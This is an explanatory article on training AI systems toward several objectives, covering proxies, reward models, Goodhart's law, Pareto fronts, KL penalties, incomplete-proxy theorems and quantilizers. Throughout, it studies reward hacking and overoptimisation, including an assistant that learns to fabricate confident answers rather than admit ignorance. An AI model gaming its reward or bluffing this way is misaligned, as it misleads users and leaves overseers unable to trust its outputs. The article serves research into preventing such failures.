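# Training AI systems on several objectives at once, and how objectives are lost

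## Objectives, trade-offs and what it means to lose one

Developers usually want more than one thing from an AI system. A company that builds an assistant on a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next) wants correct answers, and usually wants them to be safe, honest, short and cheap to produce. Learning to predict text does not achieve all of this, so developers add a second phase called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes as all the training that follows the initial learning from text. They show the model examples of good answers, score the answers it writes, and compare versions before they release one. Any of these steps can make the system better in one respect and worse in another. An objective is sacrificed when the system gets worse on it because training or selection favoured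 other objectives.

The designers of an assistant that answers customers' questions about household appliances might want it to be accurate, brief and honest, where honest means that it says when it has no basis for an answer instead of inventing one. These objectives can conflict. A fully correct answer may need several caveats, which makes it longer, and a made-up answer is often shorter than a truthful account of what the assistant does not know.

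### Objectives, rewards and proxies

An objective is a property that the designers want the system to have, whether or not anything in training measures it. A reward is a number that training is designed to increase. How well a reward captures an objective varies a lot. A word count captures brevity almost completely. Designers can measure accuracy by comparing answers with a key, at least when one exists. Honesty is harder to measure because nobody can look up whether the model had grounds for what it wrote, so the designers might ask human raters whether an answer sounds candid. Sounding candid is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

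OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the usual reason for relying on proxies, which is that judging whether a response is helpful or factually right takes careful human work, and training needs far more judgements than people can supply. So developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the human judgements, and they use its predictions as the score.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the proxy gap as r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y), where r\*(x, y) is the true worth of answer y to prompt x and r̃(x, y) is the proxy reward. A gap can be harmless, since a proxy that scores every answer ten points too high still ranks the answers correctly. It becomes a problem when the proxy ranks answers in a different order from the true objective, which is the paper's definition of a misspecified reward.

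They also point out that an evaluator gives the same score to behaviours that differ in ways people care about. An answer key, for example, awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a confident fabrication earns the same as an honest admission of ignorance. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns more than either, 0.1 on average, so a system that maximises this score will always guess instead of saying "I don't know".

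### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose the designers have four candidate versions of the assistant and test them on the same questions, with these invented results:

| Candidate | Correct answers | Average length | Admits ignorance when it has no basis for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 200 words | 80% |
| B | 80% | 80 words | 80% |
| C | 85% | 60 words | 40% |
| D | 78% | 120 words | 70% |

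One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) uses this definition for trained systems. B dominates D because it is more accurate, shorter and more honest. No other pair has a dominant option, because A has the best accuracy but the longest answers, and C has the shortest answers but the worst honesty. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing dominates, here A, B and C.

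Dominance is a reason to discard D, but it doesn't settle the choice among the other three. To choose among them, the designers have to decide how many words a point of accuracy is worth, or how little honesty they will tolerate. Scoring rules such as weights and minimum levels are ways to record that decision.

The front also depends on which options are compared. A fifth candidate with 91% correct answers, 70 words and 85% honesty would dominate both A and B and replace them on the front.

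### How training and selection apply pressure

Optimisation pressure is how far training or selection pushes a system towards high scores. Developers apply it in several ways, and an objective can survive one but be lost under another.

A language model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In gradient training, a program calculates which small change to each parameter would make a desired output more probable, makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. In supervised fine-tuning, the desired outputs are example answers. The model learns whatever the examples have in common, including features nobody chose. For instance, if the example answers are 200 words long, the assistant will also write 200-word answers.

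Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a reward function scores them. The training program then computes each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the advantages are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3. Lambert describes the update as multiplying each advantage by the parameter change that would make that answer more probable. This makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely, while the two in the middle have no effect. Because only differences between answers count, a round in which all four are equally honest does not directly train honesty, though honesty may still change as a side effect.

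Selection only chooses among existing candidates and doesn't change the model's parameters. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the developer's software returns the one with the highest score. Developers also use selection when they choose which of several finished models to release. They can combine it with gradient training, as in rejection sampling, where they fine-tune the model on the selected answers to make it more likely to produce similar ones.

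To compare pressure across such different methods, researchers measure how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(new ‖ start) = Σ new(y) · log( new(y) / start(y) )

The sum runs over all possible answers y, and new(y) and start(y) are the probabilities that the new and starting models give that answer. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and the divergence is 0. It grows fastest when the new model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is not a true distance, though it is sometimes called "KL distance", because swapping the two models generally changes the result.

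*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes a small example in which a model gives a good answer or a bad one with probability ½ each. Best-of-2 returns the bad answer only if both draws are bad, so the probability of a good answer rises to ¾. The divergence from the original model is ¾·log(1.5) + ¼·log(0.5), or about 0.13 nats. Researchers had long treated the formula log(n) − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence for best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value when each individual answer is rare and far too high when answers repeat. In the two-answer example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes.

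The bound grows only with the logarithm of n, so selecting among answers is an inefficient way to apply a lot of pressure. OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 answers per question. Reinforcement learning reaches 10 nats without having to generate that many answers for each question.

More pressure is not always better. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Call them sound, vague, and polished but wrong. The starting model gives them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes quality with an irrelevant feature, such as polish, and comes out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary output this reward looks useful, since it ranks the sound answer above the vague one and the third answer hardly ever turns up. Applying best-of-n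 to these numbers gives:

| Answers compared (n) | Average reward | Average true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 3.10 |

Mild selection removes the vague answer and raises true quality, but strong selection picks out the rare answer whose reward is too high for its quality. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. This pattern is known as Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks quality well enough when nobody optimises for it becomes unreliable once people or programs do.

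The table suggests stopping early as the remedy, and some theory builds this in. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats optimisation pressure as an adjustable parameter, and lowering it amounts to constraining the system more tightly. In reinforcement learning, developers often do something similar by subtracting a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Lambert notes that many set-ups for training reasoning models now omit the penalty.

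Even where developers use it, the penalty protects some objectives poorly. KL divergence measures how much the outputs changed, not whether they got better or worse, and developers usually average it over many prompts. Suppose one prompt in a hundred asks a question the assistant has no basis for answering, and training reduces how often it admits ignorance on those prompts from 90% to 10%. The divergence on each such prompt is large, about 1.76 nats. But if nothing else has changed, the average over all prompts is under 0.02, even though the assistant has become much less honest on those questions.

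### Four routes to loss

The simplest way to lose an objective is to leave it out of the score. Without the honesty column in the table of candidates, C beats B on everything that remains. The designers would then discard B as dominated and release C, the assistant that bluffs most often, even though they compared the candidates correctly on the remaining columns. An omitted objective may still improve along with the ones in the score, but some theorems prove that it will be lost under stated conditions.

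An objective can also be included in the score and still lose because other rewards outweigh it. This usually happens with a weighted sum, which multiplies each reward by a weight and adds the results. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, observe that a high value on one dimension of such a sum can hide a serious violation on another. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0.9 for accuracy, 1.0 for brevity and 0 for honesty averages 0.63, and beats an answer that scores 0.6 on all three. The total alone does not show which property was sacrificed.

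Sometimes the score is sound, but an objective has too little influence on the updates. If the best possible answer under the score is both brief and honest, the model may still fail to learn honesty. Among the answers it currently writes, brevity scores might range from 0.1 to 0.9 while honesty scores range only from 0.50 to 0.54. The advantages then follow brevity almost alone, so training teaches brevity. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call the resulting pattern cross-objective interference, in which the objectives that are easiest to optimise keep improving while others decline. Interference is easy to confuse with outweighing, since in both cases an objective declines despite being in the score. They differ in what a perfect optimiser would do. With the averaged score from the previous paragraph, it could still end up with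 a dishonest answer if no honest answer scored higher. With the score in this example, it would find the honest answer, though ordinary training may never do so.

Finally, later training can erode an objective that earlier training had achieved. The company fine-tunes its honest assistant on several thousand short product answers, none of which happens to include an admission of ignorance. The assistant then admits ignorance less often, though nobody intended this, because nothing in the new training reinforces the habit.

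A system can lose an objective in more than one of these ways, and each needs a different fix. For example, raising the weight on honesty will not make an assistant more honest if its honesty score measures only how candid it sounds.

### Forced and unforced trade-offs

When a system's honesty falls as its answers get shorter, the trade-off is forced only if the system is on the Pareto front. *SAHOO* (2026) describes such a trade-off between capability and alignment, where any improvement in one requires giving up some of the other. The trade-off is unforced inside the front, because some available option is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. Candidate D is inside the front, and its designers could get more accuracy, shorter answers and more honesty by switching to B.

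A system can reach the Pareto front and still have lost something unnecessarily along the way. Suppose training starts at D and ends at C. Accuracy rises from 78% to 85%, length halves, and honesty drops from 70% to 40%. Because C is on the front, the designers can truthfully report that, among these candidates, more honesty would now mean less accuracy or longer answers. But moving from D to B would have improved all three. Giving up honesty was necessary only to gain the last five points of accuracy and cut the last twenty words. Lu and Jiang similarly note that an update can raise an objective early in a training run and lower it later, even when the objectives do not conflict on the Pareto front. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence that two objectives are incompatible.

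It is easier to prove that a trade-off was avoidable than that it was forced. A single system that does better on every objective proves it was avoidable. Proving it was forced requires ruling out every system that the available data, computing power and methods could produce, and a better method may later move the front outwards. The same caution applies to the alignment tax, the general ability that a model loses when developers train it to be safe or well behaved. Measuring the tax shows how much ability one training procedure removed, but another procedure might remove less.

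### Suppressed or erased

An objective that no longer shows in a system's behaviour may still be present in the system. Training can suppress an ability, which leaves it in the model but keeps it out of the output, or erase it, in which case the model has to learn it again. If the appliance assistant has stopped volunteering that it does not know something, but still answers truthfully when a customer asks how sure it is, training has suppressed the behaviour and left the underlying ability in place.

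Researchers distinguish suppression from erasure in different ways. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts an ability as concealed if some prompt, password or trigger brings it back with no change to the parameters, and as erased if none does. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) compares how many training steps a network needs to recover old rules with how many a fresh network needs to learn them. The two criteria can give different results, since an ability that no prompt recovers may come back after a little fine-tuning. Suppression and erasure are probably better thought of as the ends of a scale. Establishing where a lost objective sits on that scale takes separate tests, and its position largely determines how much work it will take to restore.

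## Stating the objectives, and what happens to those left out

Designers can train a system only on the objectives they put into its score. They usually leave some out, because a property is hard to measure or because nobody thought to mention it. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, warned that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the outcome may be very bad. He compared this outcome to that of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold also applied to his food.

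In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) worked out when this happens and how much harm it does in a simple mathematical model.

### A model with limited resources

The model represents a state of the world as a list of L numbers, called attributes. Each attribute measures something that people value, so it serves as an objective. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example, a platform ranks content for its users, and the designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). One possible state is (2, 2, 6, 6).

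True utility is a single number for how good a state is, and it rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. In the example, it is A + B + C + D.

Resources are limited, so only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are feasible, where c is a cost function that rises with every attribute. Increasing any attribute therefore uses up resources, and decreasing it frees them. On the platform, users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the example represents by requiring A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Each attribute also has a lower bound, which is zero in this example.

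The designers then give an optimiser a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard, so suppose they choose A + B. The model assumes only that the optimiser changes the state gradually, stays within the feasible states, and continues until the proxy is as high as possible.

### Why the unmentioned attributes fall

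If the optimiser settles in some state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the optimiser has settled on a state where some unmentioned attribute, say well-being, is above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly frees some resources and leaves the proxy unchanged, since the proxy does not depend on well-being. The optimiser can use those resources to slightly increase a mentioned attribute, say revenue. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the optimiser would not have settled on the old one. The same argument rules out every state in which any unmentioned attribute is above its minimum.

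The theorem establishes what happens to the unmentioned attributes, but its proof does not refer to true utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the resulting state may not be bad.

Their Theorem 2 gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy does harm. For every level of true utility u, however low, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have true utility of at least u must be compact. For lists of numbers, compact means closed and bounded, so the set includes its own edge and doesn't extend forever in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction therefore leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u. When the condition holds, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or below, provided that the lower bound of an unmentioned attribute is low enough.

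To see why, call a state acceptable if its true utility is at least u. Because the acceptable states form a compact set, one of them has the highest proxy score. From that state, the optimiser can make the same trade as before, cutting an unmentioned attribute and raising a mentioned one, as long as the lower bound leaves room for the cut. The new state has a higher proxy score than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. An optimiser that keeps raising the score will therefore leave the set of acceptable states.

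Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that an optimiser can push to its limit while true utility keeps returning to at least u.

Compactness follows from something like diminishing returns. An attribute's sensitivity is the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂c/∂sᵢ). If utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and the marginal cost of each attribute never approaches zero, then compactness holds when every attribute's sensitivity declines towards zero as the attribute grows.

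### The recommender with numbers

Suppose the platform starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with little revenue or engagement quality but plenty of diversity and well-being. True utility is 16. As the optimiser raises A + B, it can pass through (5, 5, 5, 5), where true utility is 20, the highest value the constraint allows. Up to this point, optimising the incomplete proxy has increased true utility.

The proxy score at that state is 10, and the optimiser can still raise it. Cutting well-being from 5 to 4 frees 25 − 16 = 9 units of resources, which is enough to raise revenue from 5 to √34, or about 5.83. The proxy gains 0.83 and true utility loses 0.17. Similar trades continue, each gaining less proxy score for what it gives up, until the state is (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). Over the whole run, true utility rises from 16 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, while the proxy only rises.

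How much the platform loses depends on how many attributes the proxy includes. With equal weights, the end states are:

| Attributes in the proxy | End state | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| A, B | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 |
| A, B, C | (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0) | 17.3 |
| A, B, C, D | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Measuring diversity as well would turn the overall loss into a gain, from 16 to 17.3, though well-being would still fall to zero. A complete list is safe here only because the weights are right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proved that a complete list with the wrong weights can also do great harm.

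Now suppose the platform starts at (1, 1, 4, 4), with true utility of 10. Optimising A + B leads to the same end state, (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with diversity and well-being again at zero, but this time true utility rises to 14.1. Whether the designers regret optimising the proxy depends on where they started, and neither theorem takes the starting point into account.

### When the end is worse than the beginning

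The philosopher Sven Neth (2026) argued in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when optimising a proxy does harm.

His example has two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y, the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and lower bounds of zero. The optimiser maximises a proxy, happiness alone, and ends at about (4.25, 0), where true utility is 4.25. That is a loss for anyone who started at (3, 3), with true utility of 6, but a small gain for anyone who started at (2, 2), with true utility of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm unless the lower bounds are low enough, and in practice they might not be.

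True utility depends heavily on the lower bound on beauty. With a bound of −5 instead of 0, the optimiser ends at about (4.32, −5). Happiness rises by 0.07 points, beauty falls by five, and true utility is −0.68. With a bound of −10, true utility is −5.68. This is the unlimited loss that Theorem 2 describes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender example as meeting the theorem's conditions, but it cannot produce this loss, because a sum of squares rises with an attribute only above zero. Below zero, cutting well-being further would use up resources, so the optimiser would stop at zero even if the bound were lower.

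Compactness is too strong an assumption because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If true utility has one, every state is at least that good, so the set in Theorem 2 includes every state the resource constraint allows. That set is unbounded because the constraint lets attributes be lowered without limit. Neth shows this by replacing x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser still ends in the same corner and people still prefer the balanced state, but compactness fails.

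Theorem 2 remains mathematically correct despite this objection. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the harm is unlimited, and it cannot be unlimited if utility has a minimum. But designers usually want to know only whether they will be worse off than they could have been, or than they were before.

Neth has a separate condition for each of these. **Minimal Balance** holds if, in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the optimiser ends with every unmentioned attribute at its minimum, so if Minimal Balance holds, its final state cannot be one of the best. On the platform, the best state is (5, 5, 5, 5), and Minimal Balance holds wherever the optimiser starts. The condition depends only on which states are best, so people can accept it without agreeing on how to rank the others.

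**Actual Balance** holds if the proxy leaves out some attribute that starts above its minimum, and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. If it holds, optimising the proxy to the end will leave people worse off than doing nothing. Neth's example is a university department that maximises its number of publications. Some loss of significance per paper may be worthwhile in return for more papers, but no number of papers can make up for losing all significance.

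Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. In the platform example, which starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), true utility is initially 16. If only well-being falls to zero, the platform can still reach (5.77, 5.77, 5.77, 0), which has a higher true utility of 17.3. The same is true if only diversity falls to zero, so Actual Balance does not hold. Optimising A + B still lowers true utility to 14.1 because it reduces both attributes to zero, whereas Neth's condition applies to each separately. A version that fits the example better would require every feasible state with *all* the unmentioned attributes at their minimum to be worse than the start. The best such state has a true utility of 14.1, so this version correctly predicts a loss from 16 and does not predict one from 10.

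Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's optimum, here 20 − 14.1 = 5.9. Actual proxy loss is the true utility at the start minus the true utility at the proxy's optimum, which is 1.9 from (2, 2, 6, 6) and −4.1, a gain, from (1, 1, 4, 4). Finding out and maximising true utility is worthwhile if the effort would use up less than the ideal proxy loss of 5.9, measured on the same scale. Both measures assume that the proxy has a single optimum. When several states tie for the highest proxy score, designers could use the one with the lowest true utility.

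All of these results concern the end point of optimisation. Without further assumptions about the path to it, they don't show how soon true utility starts to fall, or whether it rises first.

### Objectives that help each other

The theorems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) assume that giving up some of any attribute always frees resources for the others. The paper's reviews at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, include the comment that assumptions of this kind are "doing a lot of work". The comment is right, since Theorem 1 depends entirely on the optimiser being able to make this trade.

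Economists had already studied a similar problem with human workers. In a 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom, workers shift their effort towards the tasks that their employer can measure. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies this model to AI systems. What happens to the other tasks depends on whether they are substitutes for the measured tasks or complements to them. In *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026), two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes further effort easier.

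A small change to the platform shows what difference this makes. Suppose only revenue A and well-being D remain, and unhappy users leave, so revenue is harder to earn when well-being is low. One such constraint is A² + D² − A·D ≤ 75. An optimiser that maximises revenue alone now ends at A = 10 and D = 5. With revenue at 10, cutting well-being from 5 to 4 would raise the left side from 75 to 76 and break the constraint. Under the original type of constraint, A² + D² ≤ 100, the same optimiser also reaches revenue of 10 but takes well-being to zero.

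Complementarity does not remove the loss altogether. The optimiser keeps only as much well-being as revenue requires, so it ends with a total of 15 for A + D, while the best state under the new constraint has about 8.7 of each, a total of 17.3. If the two attributes help each other only slightly, so that cutting well-being still frees some resources at every level, Theorem 1 applies in full.

Whether leaving out an objective is dangerous depends partly on whether it conflicts with the objectives in the score. The appliance assistant's honesty competes with its brevity, but checking the manual before answering might improve both accuracy and honesty. An optimiser also can't sacrifice an attribute it can't affect, and one NeurIPS reviewer objected in 2020 that no existing system had abilities as general as the model assumes. That objection applies less to today's general-purpose agents, though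 each system still controls only part of what people value.

### Limiting the system's impact

If changes to unmentioned attributes cause the harm, an obvious remedy is to prevent those changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider an optimiser that keeps every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true utility, as long as the proxy values the mentioned attributes correctly.

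On the platform this works well. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), with diversity and well-being held at 6, the optimiser can raise revenue and engagement quality to 3.74 each, which raises true utility from 16 to 19.5. Starting from (1, 1, 4, 4), true utility rises from 10 to 19.7. Neither run reaches 20, because the optimiser is not allowed to change diversity and well-being, which are too high in the first run and too low in the second.

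It is hard to tell a system to leave alone things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to limit how much a system changes the world overall, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain hard to do reliably. Keeping things constant can also be the wrong aim. A NeurIPS reviewer gave the example of a growing tree whose height is not part of the proxy. To hold the height constant, the system would have to keep cutting the tree. The restriction makes sense only if nothing besides the system changes the environment.

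For language models, the KL penalty is a rough version of the same idea, since it discourages change of every kind. *MONA* (2025) points out that developers have trouble choosing its strength, especially when they cannot detect the model exploiting the reward. The penalty needs to be strong enough to prevent the damage but weak enough to allow useful learning.

### Revising the proxy

Designers can also change the proxy as the world changes. On the platform, A + B is a good proxy at (2, 2, 6, 6) and a bad one after (5, 5, 5, 5), so designers could switch to C + D once revenue and engagement quality have grown too large.

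Revising the proxy doesn't help if the optimiser can do unlimited damage between checks. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the optimiser may destroy any amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. They therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces unmentioned attributes only as much as it must to raise the mentioned ones.

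Under that assumption, the designers should put the most sensitive attributes in the proxy. The sensitivity of each attribute on the platform is 1 divided by twice its value. At (2, 2, 6, 6) this is 0.25 for revenue and engagement quality and 0.083 for the other two, so the proxy should be A + B. By Theorem 3, efficient increases in such a proxy also increase true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to where it was when the designers chose the proxy. If the optimiser moves slowly and the designers revise the proxy often, these improvements can accumulate.

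The chain can stop too early. Suppose the proxy has room for two attributes and the platform has reached (4, 4, 4, 7.2). The first three attributes are equally sensitive, so no two stand out, and the theorem gives no guarantee even though true utility is 19.2 and could be 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell solve this by combining both remedies: at each step, the proxy consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser holds the rest constant. Here it would trade some of the fourth attribute for the first, reaching (5.83, 4, 4, 5.83) and a true utility of 19.7. They prove that repeating this leads to the best state, assuming that, as attributes grow, returns never increase and costs never rise more slowly.

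However, the designers need to know true utility to calculate sensitivities, and Neth and one of the NeurIPS reviewers both object that the designers don't. If they knew it, they could use it as the score. Over time the method may also need a measurement of every attribute, including those left out because nobody could measure them.

Neth suggests a less demanding approach that he calls "chill optimization". The designers need to know only whether things are getting better or worse overall. They optimise the best proxy they have, stop when true utility starts to fall, and try to build a better proxy before they continue. This does not guarantee reaching the best state. It can still go wrong, because harm may appear only after a delay, and something unrelated to the system may be causing the decline. It also requires that the designers can still switch the system off.

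*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested a form of revision on language models. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model as the score. In the iterated version, developers keep updating the reward model as the language model changes. The experiment used a second, "gold-standard" reward model in place of human preferences, so the researchers could compare the proxy with its target. Overoptimisation did less damage with each round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds and some damage remained. Further rounds can make a proxy fit its target more closely, but they will not add a property that human raters never consider when they compare answers.

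### Quantilizers

The remaining remedy is to keep the proxy and limit how hard the system optimises it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to help. If the system's capabilities are constrained enough, some proxy will still improve on present performance, however little information about the true reward the designers convey.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit optimisation, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the actions people would take, weighted by how often they would take them. It ranks these actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best.

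An example from Cross and colleagues shows why this could matter. Two trains approach a junction, and a system sets two switches. People value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn and crash. The system's proxy matches these values for the first three outcomes but gives the crash a value of 1, so a system that maximises the proxy chooses the crash every time.

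Suppose that human signallers would send both trains straight 70% of the time, turn one train 20% or 9.9% of the time, and cause a crash 0.1% of the time (these frequencies are invented). A quantilizer with q = 10% takes the top tenth of that distribution as ranked by the proxy. The crash comes first and fills 0.1 percentage points of it, and sending both trains straight fills the other 9.9. The chance of a crash is therefore 0.1/10, or 1%. Other values of q give:

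| Fraction of actions kept (q) | Chance of a crash | Average value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitating people) | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.89 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. This implies Taylor's central result, that a quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, which is ten times for q = 10% and a hundred times for q = 1%. The guarantee covers costs that nobody thought to put in the proxy, so it applies to omitted objectives. A LessWrong post, *when to use quantilization*, restates two further results. No other strategy has a better guarantee on the hidden cost for the same level of caution, and among strategies with a given limit on how much more likely any action may become, quantilizing achieves the highest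 proxy score.

These guarantees are only as good as the base distribution. Multiplying a risk by ten may be acceptable if the risk is very small, but not if it is 5%. If signallers chose among the four settings at random, the crash would already have a probability of 25%, and keeping the top half would double it. If the base distribution is drawn from people who neglect some objective, actions sampled from it will neglect that objective too.

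The post also says that the best method depends on the hidden effects. If they can only be harmful and the harm has no limit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee, though the best q may be 100%, which is plain imitation. If the harm has a known limit, taking the best action may be preferable. If hidden effects can be both extremely good and extremely bad, only imitation keeps a guarantee. A quantilizer might then avoid rare actions with huge hidden benefits, and its bound on harm does not count that loss.

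MIRI adds that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when decisions repeat, partly because the increases in probability multiply. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, a quantilizer with q = 10% can make each action ten times as likely, and the whole sequence a thousand times as likely.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a related method on models that control robots from images and written instructions. The researchers chose among 75 candidate actions using predicted safety and task scores. Because the top candidate's score is the most likely to be an overestimate, they spread the choice over several high scorers instead of always taking the top one. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings that spread the choice more widely raised this by about eight or nine percentage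 points, but spreading it very widely lost most of the gain.

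## Combining the objectives: weights, floors and priorities

Once designers have listed every objective and can measure each one, they still have to decide how to compare a system that is more accurate with one that is more honest. They can give each objective a weight, judge a system by its weakest result, set minimum levels, or rank the objectives by importance. The choice of rule can change which system they pick, and any of these rules can lead them to sacrifice an objective they deliberately included.

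### Weighted sums

The usual rule is a weighted sum, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Aligner*, write as

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K·r_K

where r₁ to r_K are the rewards for K objectives, and the weights w₁ to w_K are zero or more and add up to 1.

The weights set a fixed exchange rate between objectives. In the score 0.6*a* + 0.4*b*, one point of *a* is worth 1.5 points of *b*, however much of either the system already has. This suits objectives with a common unit, such as two kinds of running cost. It suits honesty less well if the designers would give up a little honesty when the system is very honest but none when it is already less honest than they want.

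The weights alone don't determine the outcome, because it also depends on which combinations of a and b are possible. Suppose that a and b cannot be negative and that one of two limits applies:

| Score | Best point if a + b = 10 | Best point if a² + b² = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6a + 0.4b | (10, 0) | (8.3, 5.5) |
| 0.51a + 0.49b | (10, 0) | (7.2, 6.9) |
| 0.4a + 0.6b | (0, 10) | (5.5, 8.3) |

On the straight limit, giving up a point of b always adds one point to a. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each trade adds 0.6 to the score and subtracts 0.4, so the optimiser keeps trading until b is gone. On the curved limit, each further point of a requires giving up more b than the last. The optimiser stops at (8.3, 5.5), where the loss reaches 1.5 points of b per point of a, because 1.5 points of b count as much in the score as one point of a.

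A developer who sees b disappear may raise its weight. On the straight limit, this has no effect until the weight passes 0.5, and then a disappears instead.

The available models can also leave a dent in the middle of the Pareto front. Suppose three models score (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.9) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, the models' weighted scores are 0.1 + 0.8w, 0.45 and 0.9 − 0.8w. The first model beats the balanced one when w is above 0.4375, and the third beats it when w is below 0.5625. At least one of these conditions holds for every w, so no choice of weights selects the balanced model.

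*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) uses the standard term "supported" for points that a weighted sum can reach, meaning those with the highest weighted sum for some set of positive weights. The balanced model is Pareto-optimal but unsupported.

They add that the difference disappears if the system may mix policies at random. Tossing a coin between the two lopsided models gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which is better than the balanced model on both objectives. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether each answer needs to be balanced, since a customer who asks one question gets an answer from one lopsided model or the other.

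### The right objectives at the wrong rates

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that an attribute left out of the score can fall to its minimum. Cross and colleagues studied the case where no attribute is left out. In their attributes framework, true value is a function U that rises with each of several attributes. The agent maximises another function, V, which also rises with every attribute but may trade them off at different rates.

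For example, suppose people value 2a + b but the agent maximises a + 2b. If the limit is a + b = 10, the agent ends at (0, 10), which is worth 10 to people, while the best point, (10, 0), is worth 20. If the limit is the curve a² + b² = 100, the agent ends at about (4.5, 8.9), which is worth 17.9, while the best point is worth 22.4. The same mistake loses half the possible value on the straight limit and a fifth on the curved one.

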